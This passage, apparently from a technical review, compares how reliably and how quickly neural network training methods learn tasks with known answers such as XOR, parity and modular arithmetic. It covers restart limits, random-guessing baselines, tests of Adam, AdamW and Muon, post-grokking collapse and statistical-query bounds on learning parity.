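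The result therefore depends heavily on the epoch limit, which can determine which method does better. Hamey (1991), in *Benchmarking Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, trained networks on XOR 1,000 times with each of two methods. Descending epsilon succeeded in more runs than standard backpropagation when the limit was 10,000 epochs, but backpropagation would have succeeded in more with a limit of 3,000. Hamey proposed choosing the limit that gives the least training per successful network. For backpropagation on XOR with well-tuned settings, the best limit was 49 epochs, and any limit between 26 and 235 required at most twice as much training per success.

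Hamey also calculated four different averages for backpropagation with these settings.

| Average | XOR | Encoder task |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 40 | 114 |
| Mean of runs that succeeded in time | 50 | 124 |
| Mean with the best restart limit | 59 | 124 |
| Estimated mean if training could continue indefinitely | 409 | 124 |

On XOR, 24% of runs had not succeeded after 2,000 epochs. Every run succeeded on the encoder task, in which a network must reproduce ten inputs at its outputs through only five hidden units. The averages are nearly the same on that task, so the choice between them matters mainly when some runs fail. The figure of 409 is the least certain because it relies on a statistical model of what the unfinished runs would have done.

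Hampton and colleagues used the last approach in the three-run example and counted each failure as 50,000 steps, the length of their training. In one of their setups, nine of ten runs crossed the threshold after 911 steps on average, but the single failure raises the average over all ten to 5,820. If training had lasted 100,000 steps and the tenth run had still failed, the average would have been 10,820. This measure is fair when every method has the same limit, but it means little unless the limit and the number of failures are reported with it.

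Fahlman's glossary describes another option, reporting three numbers instead of one: the median time, the average time of the successful runs and the number of failures. A run counts as a failure if it takes more than twice the median time. This avoids guessing a good restart limit, but it works only if at least half the runs succeed.

### How often is often enough?

Success rates from a few runs are very uncertain. If a method succeeds in all ten runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for the 8,192 strings. Showing that fewer than 1% of runs fail takes about 300 runs without a failure. Ootani treats differences of less than about 30 percentage points as noise when each rate comes from ten seeds, so eight successes out of ten would not count as better than six.

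Studies also differ in how often a method must succeed. Barak and colleagues tried four learning rates and counted a task as solved if, for at least one of them, at least 20% of 25 runs succeeded. Five successes in 100 runs could therefore be enough. This threshold suits their question of whether ordinary gradient training can solve sparse parity at all within a reasonable number of steps, but meeting it doesn't mean that a single run is likely to work. At a 20% success rate, getting one working network takes five attempts on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes 14. When the correct answers are known, the researcher can tell which attempt worked, so failures waste only computing time. Picking out the good run is much harder without reliable labels.

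A fair comparison must also tune each method equally well. Tuning mattered even for Tesauro and Janssens, who studied only backpropagation, because the best settings changed with the number of bits. The best learning rate was about 30 for two bits and 3 for six. A single fixed rate would have suited some sizes better than others and distorted the comparison between them, so they searched for the best settings at each size. Up to five bits, they trained 10,000 networks per combination of settings because training times varied by several orders of magnitude. At seven and eight bits this took too much computation, and they considered those times accurate only to within 50%.

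The same applies to comparisons between optimisers. At a learning rate of 0.001, Wang's networks first crossed the threshold in 22% fewer steps with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW. At 0.003, they needed 5% more steps with Muon. A study that used only one of these rates could have reported either optimiser as faster, depending on the rate it used.

Tuning introduces a bias, because the setting that scores best out of many usually owes part of its score to luck. Hamey guarded against this by choosing the settings in one set of runs and estimating most of the results from 10,000 new runs. The methods being compared should also be tuned equally. If one method uses the best of twenty learning rates and the other uses a default, the comparison favours the first even if the two are equally good.

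### Could random guessing solve the task?

A training method can succeed quickly and reliably on a task that is too easy to be a useful test. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999), in *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, looked for such tasks without training the network. They set all its weights at random and checked whether it classified every training example correctly. If it didn't, they drew new weights.

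Recurrent networks read a sequence one element at a time and feed their units' outputs back in at the next step, so earlier elements can influence later ones. These networks were hard to train on long sequences because the corrections that backpropagation computes tend to shrink exponentially as they pass back through the steps. Researchers proposed several remedies and compared them on a few standard tasks.

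Each training set had 100 sequences, 50 from each of two classes. In nearly all the tasks the sequences were 500 to 600 steps long, longer than in most earlier studies. Schmidhuber and colleagues drew each weight from the range −100 to 100 and accepted a network only if its final output was within 0.1 of the target for all 100 sequences. They then tested each accepted network on 100 new sequences, and it always classified at least 99% of them correctly. To avoid the objection that they had tailored the network to the task, they used the same two layouts for most of the experiments. One was fully connected and usually had a single hidden unit, and the other had ten hidden units with fewer connections. Each result is an average over at least ten repetitions.

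| Task | Random guesses needed | Published methods |
|---|---|---|
| Latch, adjustable inputs | 6 | 1,600 trials |
| Latch, fixed inputs | 22 | no direct comparison |
| 2-sequence, first element decides | 718 or 1,247 | no direct comparison |
| 2-sequence, first three elements decide | about 68,000 | 2,900 trials |
| Parity | 250 to 2,906 | 3,400 trials, with 12% errors |
| Parity with noisy inputs | 41,400 | about the same as without noise |

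In the latch task, the first element of each sequence shows its class, which the network must remember through the hundreds of noisy elements that follow. The easiest version has only three adjustable numbers: one weight and the two starting inputs. Getting their signs right is almost enough to solve the task, and there are only eight combinations of signs, so it is unsurprising that about six guesses suffice.

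The 2-sequence task is similar, but the inputs are fixed and the class can depend on several elements. Guessing did well when only the first element mattered, but it needed about 68,000 attempts on the version used for the published results, in which the first three elements matter. A network for that version must recognise a pattern as well as remember it. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the best published method seems faster on this version, although each guess takes much less computation than a trial of that method.

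On the parity task, with several hundred elements per sequence, each 1 or −1, guessing found a solution in 2,906 attempts with the fully connected layout and 2,797 with the other. Removing the connections from hidden units to themselves in the second layout reduced this to 250. An earlier study had tested six methods on sequences of just 25 to 50 steps. Only simulated annealing, a form of random search that gradually becomes more selective, reached zero errors, and it needed about 810,000 trials. A later method took about 3,400 trials on sequences of 250 to 500 steps and still got 12% of them wrong.

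To compute the parity of hundreds of bits, an extension of XOR, a recurrent network only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, switching whenever it reads a 1. It uses the same few weights at every step, so longer strings don't require more weights. A network that receives all the bits at once has separate weights for each bit, so it needs more as the string gets longer.

Noise made guessing much less effective. When Schmidhuber and colleagues added random values between −0.2 and 0.2 to the inputs, the fully connected layout needed 41,400 guesses instead of 2,906. The best published method was then much faster, even though each of its trials took twice as long as a guess. Bengio had already warned that noise or a different representation of the inputs could make guessing less successful, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) mention in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time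 Lag Problems*, which includes an earlier version of the guessing results. Many of the published results that guessing had beaten were Bengio's own, and he became a co-author of the 1999 study.

Guessing also worked on three tasks in which the network decides whether a string follows a simple grammar. It took between 182 and 35,610 attempts, depending on the grammar and the layout, whereas the networks in an earlier study were trained on 23,000 to 210,000 sequences. Schmidhuber and colleagues add that gradient descent also gives reasonable results if the training sequences are as short as in that study.

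Randomly guessing the weights solves some tasks quickly because a large share of all possible weight settings works. Such solutions usually lie in regions where moderate changes to the weights hardly affect the error, so the exact values don't matter. The range of the guesses does matter, however, and guessing between −0.1 and 0.1 may give quite different results from guessing between −5 and 5. Guessing becomes hopeless when a task requires many weights to be right at once or a few weights to be very precise.

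XOR is an easy task. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that many standard networks without feedback can solve it in fewer than 100 random guesses at the weights. Testing a guess takes at most four presentations and no gradient calculations, so guessing takes about as much computation as the 245 presentations that Chauvin's networks needed with backpropagation. Differences in training time on XOR are therefore weak evidence that one method is better at finding rare solutions.

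Schmidhuber and colleagues recommended guessing as a routine comparison for new methods, not as a way to train networks. They also recommended designing tasks on which guessing fails, for example by using real-valued inputs and outputs. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already used such a task to promote their own network design, Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM). Each step supplies a random number between −1 and 1, two of the numbers are marked, and the network must output the sum of those two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to within 0.04. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried guessing with various networks and could not solve the task in a reasonable time. LSTM solved it after 74,000 training sequences when the sequences were about 100 steps long, and after 853,000 when they were about 1,000 steps long. It never got more than 3 of 2,560 test sequences wrong.

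A task that can be solved by guessing the weights of one type of network may still be a good test for another, as Schmidhuber and colleagues themselves point out. Parity is an example. Their results are for recurrent networks that read one bit at a time, and are little evidence about sparse parity in networks that receive all the bits together. Barak and colleagues calculate that, for standard designs, the chance of randomly drawing weights that come close to a sparse parity rule shrinks exponentially with the number of bits.

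The spread of training times can also help to show whether a method is searching at random. A search that repeatedly guesses three of the 50 bits in (50, 3)-parity has a 1 in 19,600 chance of being right each time, so about 1% of such searches would succeed within 200 guesses. In a million training runs on sparse parity, Barak and colleagues found none that finished far earlier than the typical run, which is strong evidence that gradient descent was not searching at random.

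## Which training methods reach the correct solution most often and fastest?

No training method is best on every task with known correct answers. On modular subtraction, Adam was the fastest of the older optimisers when there were more than three classes. On modular addition, Muon usually reaches high test accuracy sooner than AdamW. How much faster these methods are, and sometimes whether they are faster at all, depends on the task, the learning rate and whether the network must keep its accuracy after reaching it.

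### Backpropagation and quickprop on parity

In 1988, Tesauro and Janssens measured how much longer training takes with each extra bit of parity. They used backpropagation with momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous weight change to the current one, so steps in the same direction build up. Fahlman ran quickprop on the same networks, with 2n hidden units for n bits. Quickprop treats the loss as a parabola in each weight, estimates the parabola from the last two slopes, and moves the weight towards its lowest point.

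| Bits | Backpropagation, presentations | Backpropagation, epochs | Quickprop, epochs | Quickprop runs restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 24 | 5.7 | 0 of 100 |
| 3 | 265 | 33 | 7.4 | 0 of 100 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 75 | 15.3 | 2 of 100 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 128 | 22.2 | 7 of 100 |
| 6 | 20,000 | 312 | 56.0 | 15 of 100 |
| 7 | 100,000 | 781 | 72.8 | 6 of 100 |
| 8 | 500,000 | 1,953 | 172.2 | 2 of 25 |

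With backpropagation, the number of presentations needed to learn n-bit parity grew roughly as 4ⁿ. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible inputs, and the network also had to see each input about twice as often. Tesauro and Janssens called this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive because it covers only two to eight bits. They still concluded that backpropagation was effectively useless for large parity problems, and that researchers should reserve it for tasks in which small groups of input variables help predict the answer.

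Quickprop needed about a quarter as many epochs as backpropagation at two bits and about an eleventh as many at eight. Fahlman also changed the error function, the activation function and the range of the starting weights, so the difference may not be due to quickprop alone. Tesauro and Janssens did little tuning at seven and eight bits, which may be why quickprop's lead is largest there. The averaging favours backpropagation, though, because only Fahlman's ordinary mean counts slow and restarted runs in full. Quickprop was probably faster, but the number of epochs it needed still nearly doubled with each added bit.

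Settings that sped up training could also make it less reliable. Tesauro and Janssens found that successful runs finished faster with a higher learning rate, higher momentum or larger starting weights. But beyond a certain point, the share of runs that got stuck rose quickly. The best settings were just below that point.

### Nine optimisers on subtraction modulo a prime

Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg compared a much wider range of methods. They trained their subtraction network with nine optimisers, nine activation functions and several learning rates, and ran each combination ten times. Training stopped when the network had classified 20p² noisy examples (two full batches) in a row correctly. They then tested it on all p² pairs without noise, and a run succeeded only if every answer was right. A run that reached 10,000 batches without stopping counted as a failure.

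Runs failed in three ways. Some never got much above 40% accuracy on the training examples. Others reached at least 85%, and as much as 98% for the larger primes, but stayed there for thousands of batches. The rest met the stopping rule but then got at least one pair wrong in the exhaustive test. Each pair appears about 20 times in 20p² random examples, so these networks had presumably only barely learned some pairs.

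Seven of the optimisers were standard, including plain gradient descent, momentum, and Nesterov momentum, which measures the slope slightly ahead of the current weights. Adagrad divides each weight's step by the accumulated size of all its past gradients, so the steps keep shrinking. RMSProp and Adadelta use recent gradients instead, and Adam combines RMSProp with momentum. The table gives the average number of batches in successful runs, at each optimiser's best learning rate.

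| Optimiser | p = 2 | p = 5 | p = 23 | p = 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 172 | 151 | 137 | 169 |
| RMSProp | 80 | 362 | 237 | 273 |
| Adagrad | 45 | 266 | 526 | 658 |
| Nesterov | 104 | 591 | 453 | 1,061 |
| Plain gradient descent | 64 | 401 | 520 | 1,442 |
| Momentum | 36 | 459 | 512 | 8,682 |
| Adadelta | 1,112 | 1,259 | 1,319 | fewer than 5 of 10 runs succeeded |

Adam was the fastest for every prime from 5 to 61, and it succeeded most often. On XOR (p = 2), however, it was slower than every other method except Adadelta, and momentum was nearly five times as fast as Adam. Testing only on XOR would therefore have favoured momentum, which was the slowest of the methods that succeeded at p = 61.

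Adam and RMSProp also worked best at much lower learning rates (0.1 or 0.01) than most of the other methods, which needed 1, or 5 when there were many classes.

ELU was the best activation function. It leaves positive values unchanged and turns a negative value z into eᶻ − 1, so its output levels off at −1. ReLU outputs 0 for every negative value. With Adam and p = 11, networks needed 177 batches with ELU, 250 with the sigmoid and 1,814 with ReLU. At p = 61, the gap between ELU and ReLU was smaller, at 169 batches against 207. A version of ELU made of three straight segments did about as well, so the difference isn't due to ELU being smooth while ReLU has a corner. Thierry-Mieg and Thierry-Mieg think it comes from how the functions treat small negative values. ReLU blocks them, so a unit that gives a slightly negative result stops learning from that example.

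The remaining two optimisers, L4-Adam and L4-Momentum, reset the learning rate at every step to try to cut the loss by a constant proportion. L4-Adam did very well on batches of 10p² examples, whatever its starting learning rate, but it was one of the worst methods on batches of p²/10. A batch that small contains at most a tenth of the possible pairs, and a large step that improves the answers for those pairs can worsen them for the rest. The ranking of the other optimisers didn't change with the batch size.

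These networks saw every pair during training, so the results don't measure how soon a network can fill in missing entries. Most work since 2022 has studied missing entries and compared AdamW with Muon.

### How AdamW and Muon change the weights

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages the recent gradients g, and the other, v, averages their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

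v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how much weight the averages give to older gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero. If a weight's gradient is steady, m and √v have the same size and the step is about η, whether the gradient is 10 or 0.001. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves. AdamW adds weight decay by also multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

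Muon treats a layer's weights as one matrix instead of a collection of separate numbers. An update to this matrix changes the layer's response more strongly for some patterns of input than for others. Singular values measure how strongly the update acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon makes them all roughly equal, in three steps:

1. It adds the new gradient matrix G to a decaying sum of earlier ones: B ← μB + G.
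2. It replaces B with an orthogonalised version. Any matrix can be written as B = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain the directions and Σ the singular values. Setting every nonzero singular value to 1 leaves O = UVᵀ.
3. It subtracts ηγO from the weights, where γ is a scale factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. Most versions also apply weight decay.

For example, suppose a layer with two inputs and two outputs has a steady gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient's singular values are 3, for inputs that rise together, and 1, for inputs that move in opposite directions. Adam changes all four weights by the same amount, so its update has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). The singular values of this update are 2 and 0, so it doesn't change how the layer responds when the inputs move in opposite directions. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both of its singular values are 1, so it changes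 the layer's response to both kinds of input equally.

Computing singular values exactly is slow, so Muon uses an approximation called the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first scales B so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces each singular value s with a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵. With the usual coefficients (a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315), a singular value of 0.01 grows to 0.03 after one iteration and 0.70 after five. A singular value of 1 becomes 0.70 after one iteration and is also 0.70 after five. Directions with very unequal strengths therefore have similar strengths after five iterations, but not after one.

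Orthogonalisation also fixes the length of the step, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the steps shrink as the gradient does. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied a simplified version without momentum, in which every nonzero gradient gives a step of the same length. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, every network labelled all its training pairs correctly and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on the unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They point out that a fixed step length keeps the weights moving but doesn't guarantee that the movement is useful.

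Muon works only on matrices. Wang describes the standard practice as using Muon for the hidden layers and AdamW for the embeddings and the output layer, so AdamW still trains part of a "Muon network".

### Muon against AdamW

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, trained transformers on addition, multiplication, division, exponentiation and greatest common divisors modulo 97, and on the parity of 10-bit numbers. They trained on 50–80% of the examples for each task and recorded the first epoch with at least 95% accuracy on the rest. Reaching that accuracy took an average of 153.09 epochs with AdamW and 102.89 with Muon, about a third fewer. These averages pool all the tasks and three variants of the softmax function, so they don't show whether Muon was faster on each task. Tveit and colleagues gave the two optimisers equivalent weight decay but don't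 describe searching for the best learning rate for each.

They credited both Muon's orthogonalised updates and its control of the updates' scale. Wang tested these two features by switching them off one at a time in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the addition table. The times are averages over five seeds.

| Update | First-crossing time | Sustained time |
|---|---|---|
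| Standard Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalisation without the scale factor | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scale factor without orthogonalisation | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Without orthogonalisation, the speed-up disappeared and training times varied widely between seeds, but removing the scale factor made nothing worse. This is good evidence that orthogonalisation produces the gain, at least in this network. Wang tested only Muon's own scale factor, so other ways of controlling the size of the weights may still play a role.

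Wang also tried a variant of Muon with one Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five and no scale factor, this time with eight seeds. It was the fastest method to first cross 95%, taking 1,395 steps on average compared with 1,750 for standard Muon. But six of the eight networks later collapsed, some of them to between 23% and 38% accuracy, and the variant's sustained time was 3,800 steps against Muon's 1,750. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the variant was faster than standard Muon by both measures (4,875 steps against 5,481) and just as stable.

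Standard Muon may be less stable than it appears from these figures. In separate four-seed runs at the original learning rate of 0.001, its average first-crossing time was again 1,856 steps, but its average sustained time was 4,744. Those runs lasted more than 7,700 steps, and longer training leaves more time for a relapse. Muon was still faster than AdamW, whose sustained time in the same runs was 6,044 steps.

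The task matters as well. The table gives first-crossing times for three operations, with eight seeds for addition and five for the others.

| Update | Addition | Multiplication | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2,388 | 2,250 | 5,850 |
| Standard Muon | 1,750 | 1,850 | 8,925 (4 of 5 runs) |
| Muon without the scale factor | 1,630 | 1,710 | 6,230 |
| The same, with one iteration | 1,395 | 1,390 | 5,040 |

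On subtraction, standard Muon took about 50% longer than AdamW, and one run in five failed. Wang blames the scale factor, and removing it eliminated most of the slowdown. Wang writes that both variants without the factor beat AdamW, but by these averages only the one-iteration variant did. So orthogonalisation with the usual five iterations sped up training on addition and multiplication but not on subtraction.

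*Second-Order Muon Done Right* (2026) describes Go-MUON, an attempt to improve on Muon that uses estimates of the loss function's curvature to rescale the momentum before orthogonalising it, and applies a matching correction afterwards. Trained on half the table for addition modulo 103, Go-MUON reached 99% accuracy on five tests in a row after 290 steps, against 2,320 for Muon. For addition modulo 107, it took 220 steps against 4,520. These are single runs, with only two learning rates tried for each optimiser. Go-MUON's modulo-107 network also kept dropping below 99% afterwards, as late as step 4,470, close to when the Muon network first met the five-test criterion.

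### Networks that learn the rule and then lose it

Most of these comparisons end within a few thousand steps. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) trained one-layer transformers for 100,000 steps on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the table. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay for Muon and eleven for AdamW. They counted a network as having generalised when it scored at least 95% in five tests in a row.

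| | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that generalised | 9 of 9 | 7 of 11 |
| Fastest setting, one seed | 5,400 steps | 6,300 steps |
| Selected setting, median of five seeds | 5,400 steps | 8,300 steps |
| Selected setting, range over five seeds | 5,300–5,400 steps | 4,000–11,700 steps |
| Settings that later fell below 95% | 9 of 9 | 4 of 7 |

Muon was faster on average and far more consistent, although AdamW's fastest seed beat all five of Muon's. The medians are not directly comparable, because Janati and colleagues chose the two optimisers' settings differently. For AdamW, they used the fastest setting that had kept its accuracy in a trial run. No Muon setting had kept its accuracy, so they used the fastest. With AdamW's fastest setting overall, three of five seeds never generalised and all five finished near chance accuracy.

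After the networks generalised, accuracy at the selected settings was clearly steadier with AdamW than with Muon. Each of the five Muon networks fell below 95% in 137 to 321 of roughly 950 later tests, with accuracy as low as 16%. Of the five AdamW networks, four fell below 95% once or twice and one never did.

The collapses were sudden, and Janati and colleagues traced them to the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. AdamW trains this layer even in a Muon network. In one run, the network classified every test pair correctly with the output layer from just before the collapse, but only 0.93% of them with the layer from one step later. The collapsed networks' features still contained the answer, since new output layers fitted to them using only the training pairs reached at least 98% accuracy on the unseen pairs.

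Rounding errors partly caused the collapses. When a network is almost certain of every training answer, the gradients are tiny. The gradients for the different class scores should add up to zero, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic they don't quite. Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it can turn a minute error into a real change in the weights. The average of the feature vectors had also grown to a length of more than 10,000. With an average that large, even a small change in the output layer shifts each class's score by an amount that is the same for all inputs, and this shift can outweigh the correct answer. Adding this shift alone reproduced each collapse almost exactly. It is still unclear how the rounding errors, the growth of the features and Adam's stored averages reinforce one another before the collapse.

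Calculating the loss more accurately from step 6,000 prevented joint collapses on training and test pairs in all five networks up to step 100,000. Cutting Muon's learning rate to a tenth prevented none. When the embeddings and the output layer were frozen after the network had generalised, every test accuracy measured in five runs was at least 95%. However, when Janati and colleagues added a normalisation step to the network, all four new runs collapsed despite the more accurate loss, this time because of updates to the embeddings, which AdamW also trains.

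### Equalising the gradient without momentum

If orthogonalisation makes Muon fast, it should also help without Muon's momentum. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) tested this in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*. Their method computes the exact singular value decomposition of the current gradient matrix, G = USVᵀ, and uses UVᵀ as the update.

Their argument for it starts from a linear model with two input features, one of which varies much less than the other. If the smaller feature has variance ε and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent removes a fraction ηε of the error in that feature's weight. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, halving the error takes about 690 steps. The model may fit the training examples using the larger feature alone, while the weight that matters for new examples is still far from its correct value. If both weights are learned at the same speed, each step removes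 a tenth of the error, and halving it takes about seven steps. The gradients of a real network trained on addition modulo 97 were similarly unequal throughout training.

They compared the method with plain gradient descent in networks with one hidden layer. They also tried column normalisation, a substitute that takes less computation and only scales every column of the gradient matrix to the same length. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach 95% test accuracy.

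| Task | Plain gradient descent | Egalitarian | Column normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 79 | 10,099 | 222 | 863 |
| Addition modulo 97 | 5,392 | 116 | 328 |
| Addition modulo 127 | 3,293 | 62 | 133 |
| (400, 2)-parity | 7,873 | 109 | 520 |
| (100, 3)-parity | 1,784 | 115 | 120 |
| (50, 4)-parity | 5,273 | 254 | never |

The egalitarian method greatly reduces the number of epochs needed, but each epoch takes longer to compute. On addition modulo 97, it needed 46 times fewer epochs and 14 times less time. Column normalisation needed almost three times as many epochs as the egalitarian method but finished slightly sooner, in 10.3 seconds rather than 10.9. However, column normalisation never reached the threshold on (50, 4)-parity.

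Two features of the design favour the new method. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob list one learning rate per task, not one per method, although orthogonalising a gradient changes the length of the step and so probably the best rate. They also switch back to plain gradient descent once validation results show that the network has generalised. This is sensible in practice, but the results therefore don't show whether a network would keep its accuracy if the egalitarian updates continued.

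On a two-layer transformer learning multiplication modulo 97, the method cut the number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy from 55,780 with Adam to 1,170, but training became very unstable. An approximate version that kept only 36 directions was stable and took 980 steps. Grokfast, an earlier method that amplifies the slowly changing part of the gradient, took 910 steps. Grokfast doesn't orthogonalise the gradient, so a large speed-up doesn't require equal singular values.

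### How much of the gain comes from tuning?

The largest speed-ups come from comparisons with a slow baseline, and tuning an existing optimiser can save more time than many new optimisers do. Lopatin, Kozyrev and Pechen (2025), in *Predator-Prey Model*, trained two copies of a network's weights together, with one copy chasing the other to drive movement along flat stretches of the loss function. On division modulo 97, their best version needed about 100 times fewer iterations than AdamW, which took around 4,000 epochs with standard settings, including a weight decay of 0.01. In the sweep by Janati and colleagues, on a different task and network, AdamW at the same learning rate failed to generalise within 100,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.1, but took 52,500 steps with a decay of 1 and 8,200 with a decay of 3.

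The learning rate has a similar effect on first-crossing times. In Wang's runs, raising it from 0.0003 to 0.003 cut AdamW's first-crossing time from 6,750 steps to 838, a far larger change than switching to Muon made at any single rate. The networks still took about as long to settle at the solution, with a sustained time of 7,633 steps at the low rate and 7,769 at the high one. At the higher rate, Muon's first-crossing time was no longer shorter than AdamW's, but its sustained time still was, at 6,631 steps.

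In several independent studies, networks trained with orthogonalised updates first succeeded on modular addition earlier, although the studies used different networks and different ways of computing the update. The advantage may be greater when the task is harder. In single runs by Janati and colleagues with only 20% of the table, Muon generalised after 15,100 steps and AdamW not at all. With four layers instead of one, Muon took 52,600 steps, and AdamW had not generalised after 300,000. Muon can also fail in deep networks. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) reports that plain Muon never learned an arithmetic task in a 24-layer transformer. A modified version, which stops the weights from drifting in directions that don't affect the network's output, succeeded with ten of eleven seeds.

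## Why is parity hard for gradient descent, and how do networks learn it anyway?

All the optimisers compared so far compute their steps from gradients, and on parity a gradient contains very little information about which bits matter. Networks can still learn the parity of a few hidden bits, because small effects in the gradient add up over many steps. But the computation required grows steeply with the number of relevant bits, and on larger problems ordinary training fails.

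### A nearly right guess looks like a wrong one

When bits are +1 or −1, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 3 determine the label and a learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the label by the guess gives +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ:

(x₁x₂x₃)(x₁x₂x₄) = x₁²x₂²x₃x₄ = x₃x₄

When two parities are multiplied, the shared bits disappear because (+1)² and (−1)² both equal 1. The remaining bits are random and independent, so x₃x₄ is +1 half of the time and its average is 0. The product of parities over any two different sets of bits also averages 0, since at least one unshared bit always remains. Mathematicians call such functions orthogonal. A guess with two of the three bits right therefore scores no better than one with none right.

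Twenty noiseless examples are usually enough to identify the three relevant bits in (50, 3)-parity. With more relevant bits, there are far more candidate sets of bits, but reaching the same certainty takes only slightly more examples.

| Relevant bits among 50 | Candidate sets | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19,600 | 20 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 24 |
| 5 | 2,118,760 | 27 |
| 10 | about 10 billion | 39 |

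The expensive part is finding the one set that fits.

### Learning from averages

A gradient is an average over examples. The statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, describes learners that receive only averages. The learner submits a function of the input and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average value with an error of up to τ.

Because parities are orthogonal, the squares of a function's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of τ or more with it. For the rest, the correlation is smaller than the error allowed in a reply, so the reply may not distinguish them. With τ = 0.1, one query can rule out at most 100 sets, and ruling out 19,600 takes about 196 queries. With τ = 0.01, one query can rule out up to 10,000 sets, but estimating an average that precisely takes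 about 10,000 examples instead of 100. The number of queries multiplied by 1/τ² must be at least roughly the number of candidate sets, which grows like nᵏ. For k = 3, doubling the number of bits raises this minimum about eightfold.

Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses each example separately. With bits written as 0 and 1, let aᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if not. The input 10110 with label 1 then gives the equation a₁ + a₃ + a₄ = 1 (mod 2). Roughly n examples determine every aᵢ, and solving the equations takes about n³ operations, however many bits are relevant. Averaging the examples destroys these equations, and each wrong label makes one of them false. Barak and colleagues flipped 49% of the training labels at random, and some networks still learned (50, 3)-parity perfectly. This is strong evidence that the networks were not implicitly using Gaussian elimination.

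The same limit appears in the gradients. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that the variance of the gradient across all possible target parities is at most F²/N, where F bounds the size of the network's own gradient and N is the number of candidate sets. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The gradients for different targets then typically differ by less than a billionth of F, which rounding errors can easily hide.

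The earlier proof assumes gradients averaged over all possible inputs. Kim and Suzuki extended it to a finite training set, but oddly, their guarantee that parity is hard to learn weakens with fewer examples. In a sample of m examples, two different parities usually have an accidental correlation of about 1/√m, so they are no longer exactly orthogonal. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that networks learned (20, 6)-parity faster from a small fixed set than from all possible strings.

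These lower bounds allow the errors in the gradient to take the worst possible values, but the noise in real training is random, so the bounds don't prove that any particular training run must fail. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a batch of examples, can even solve parity efficiently if the gradients are very accurate and the network is designed for the purpose.

### Long plateaus and sudden success

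Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks could learn sparse parity at a cost close to the statistical-query limit. They used 15 main network designs, including:

- networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, using either ReLU or the activation function zᵏ
- single units with a wavy activation function, such as a sine, which can compute parity on their own
- PolyNets, which multiply k weighted sums together.

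They trained each design on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, using batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples, three ways of drawing the starting weights and three loss functions. Every combination met their lenient threshold of 20% successful runs within 100,000 steps, and with large enough batches nearly all runs succeeded. Small transformers also learned the task, but needed Adam and batches of at least 16.

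In most designs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Two results count against explaining this curve as a random search that eventually hits on the solution. First, none of a million runs succeeded unusually early. Second, Barak and colleagues tried widths from one unit to three million, with 1,000 runs per setting, and found that training times levelled off as the networks grew. If each hidden unit were searching at random, a network with 1,000 times as many units should finish about 1,000 times sooner.

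### The signal in the first gradient

As a small example of what the gradient contains, suppose a single ReLU unit receives five bits, all with weight 1, and the label is y = x₁x₂. The unit is on when at least three bits are +1. Let the loss be −yŷ, where ŷ is the unit's output, so that the loss is lower when the output and label have the same sign. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is then minus the average of y·xᵢ, where inputs that leave the unit off count as 0.

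1. For the relevant bit x₁, y·x₁ = x₁x₂x₁ = x₂, which is a single bit.
2. For the irrelevant bit x₃, y·x₃ = x₁x₂x₃, a product of three bits.
3. When most of the bits are +1, x₂ is probably +1 too. The average of x₂ over the 32 inputs, with zeros when the unit is off, is 6/32.
4. The product of three bits has a weaker link with the majority. Its average is −2/32.

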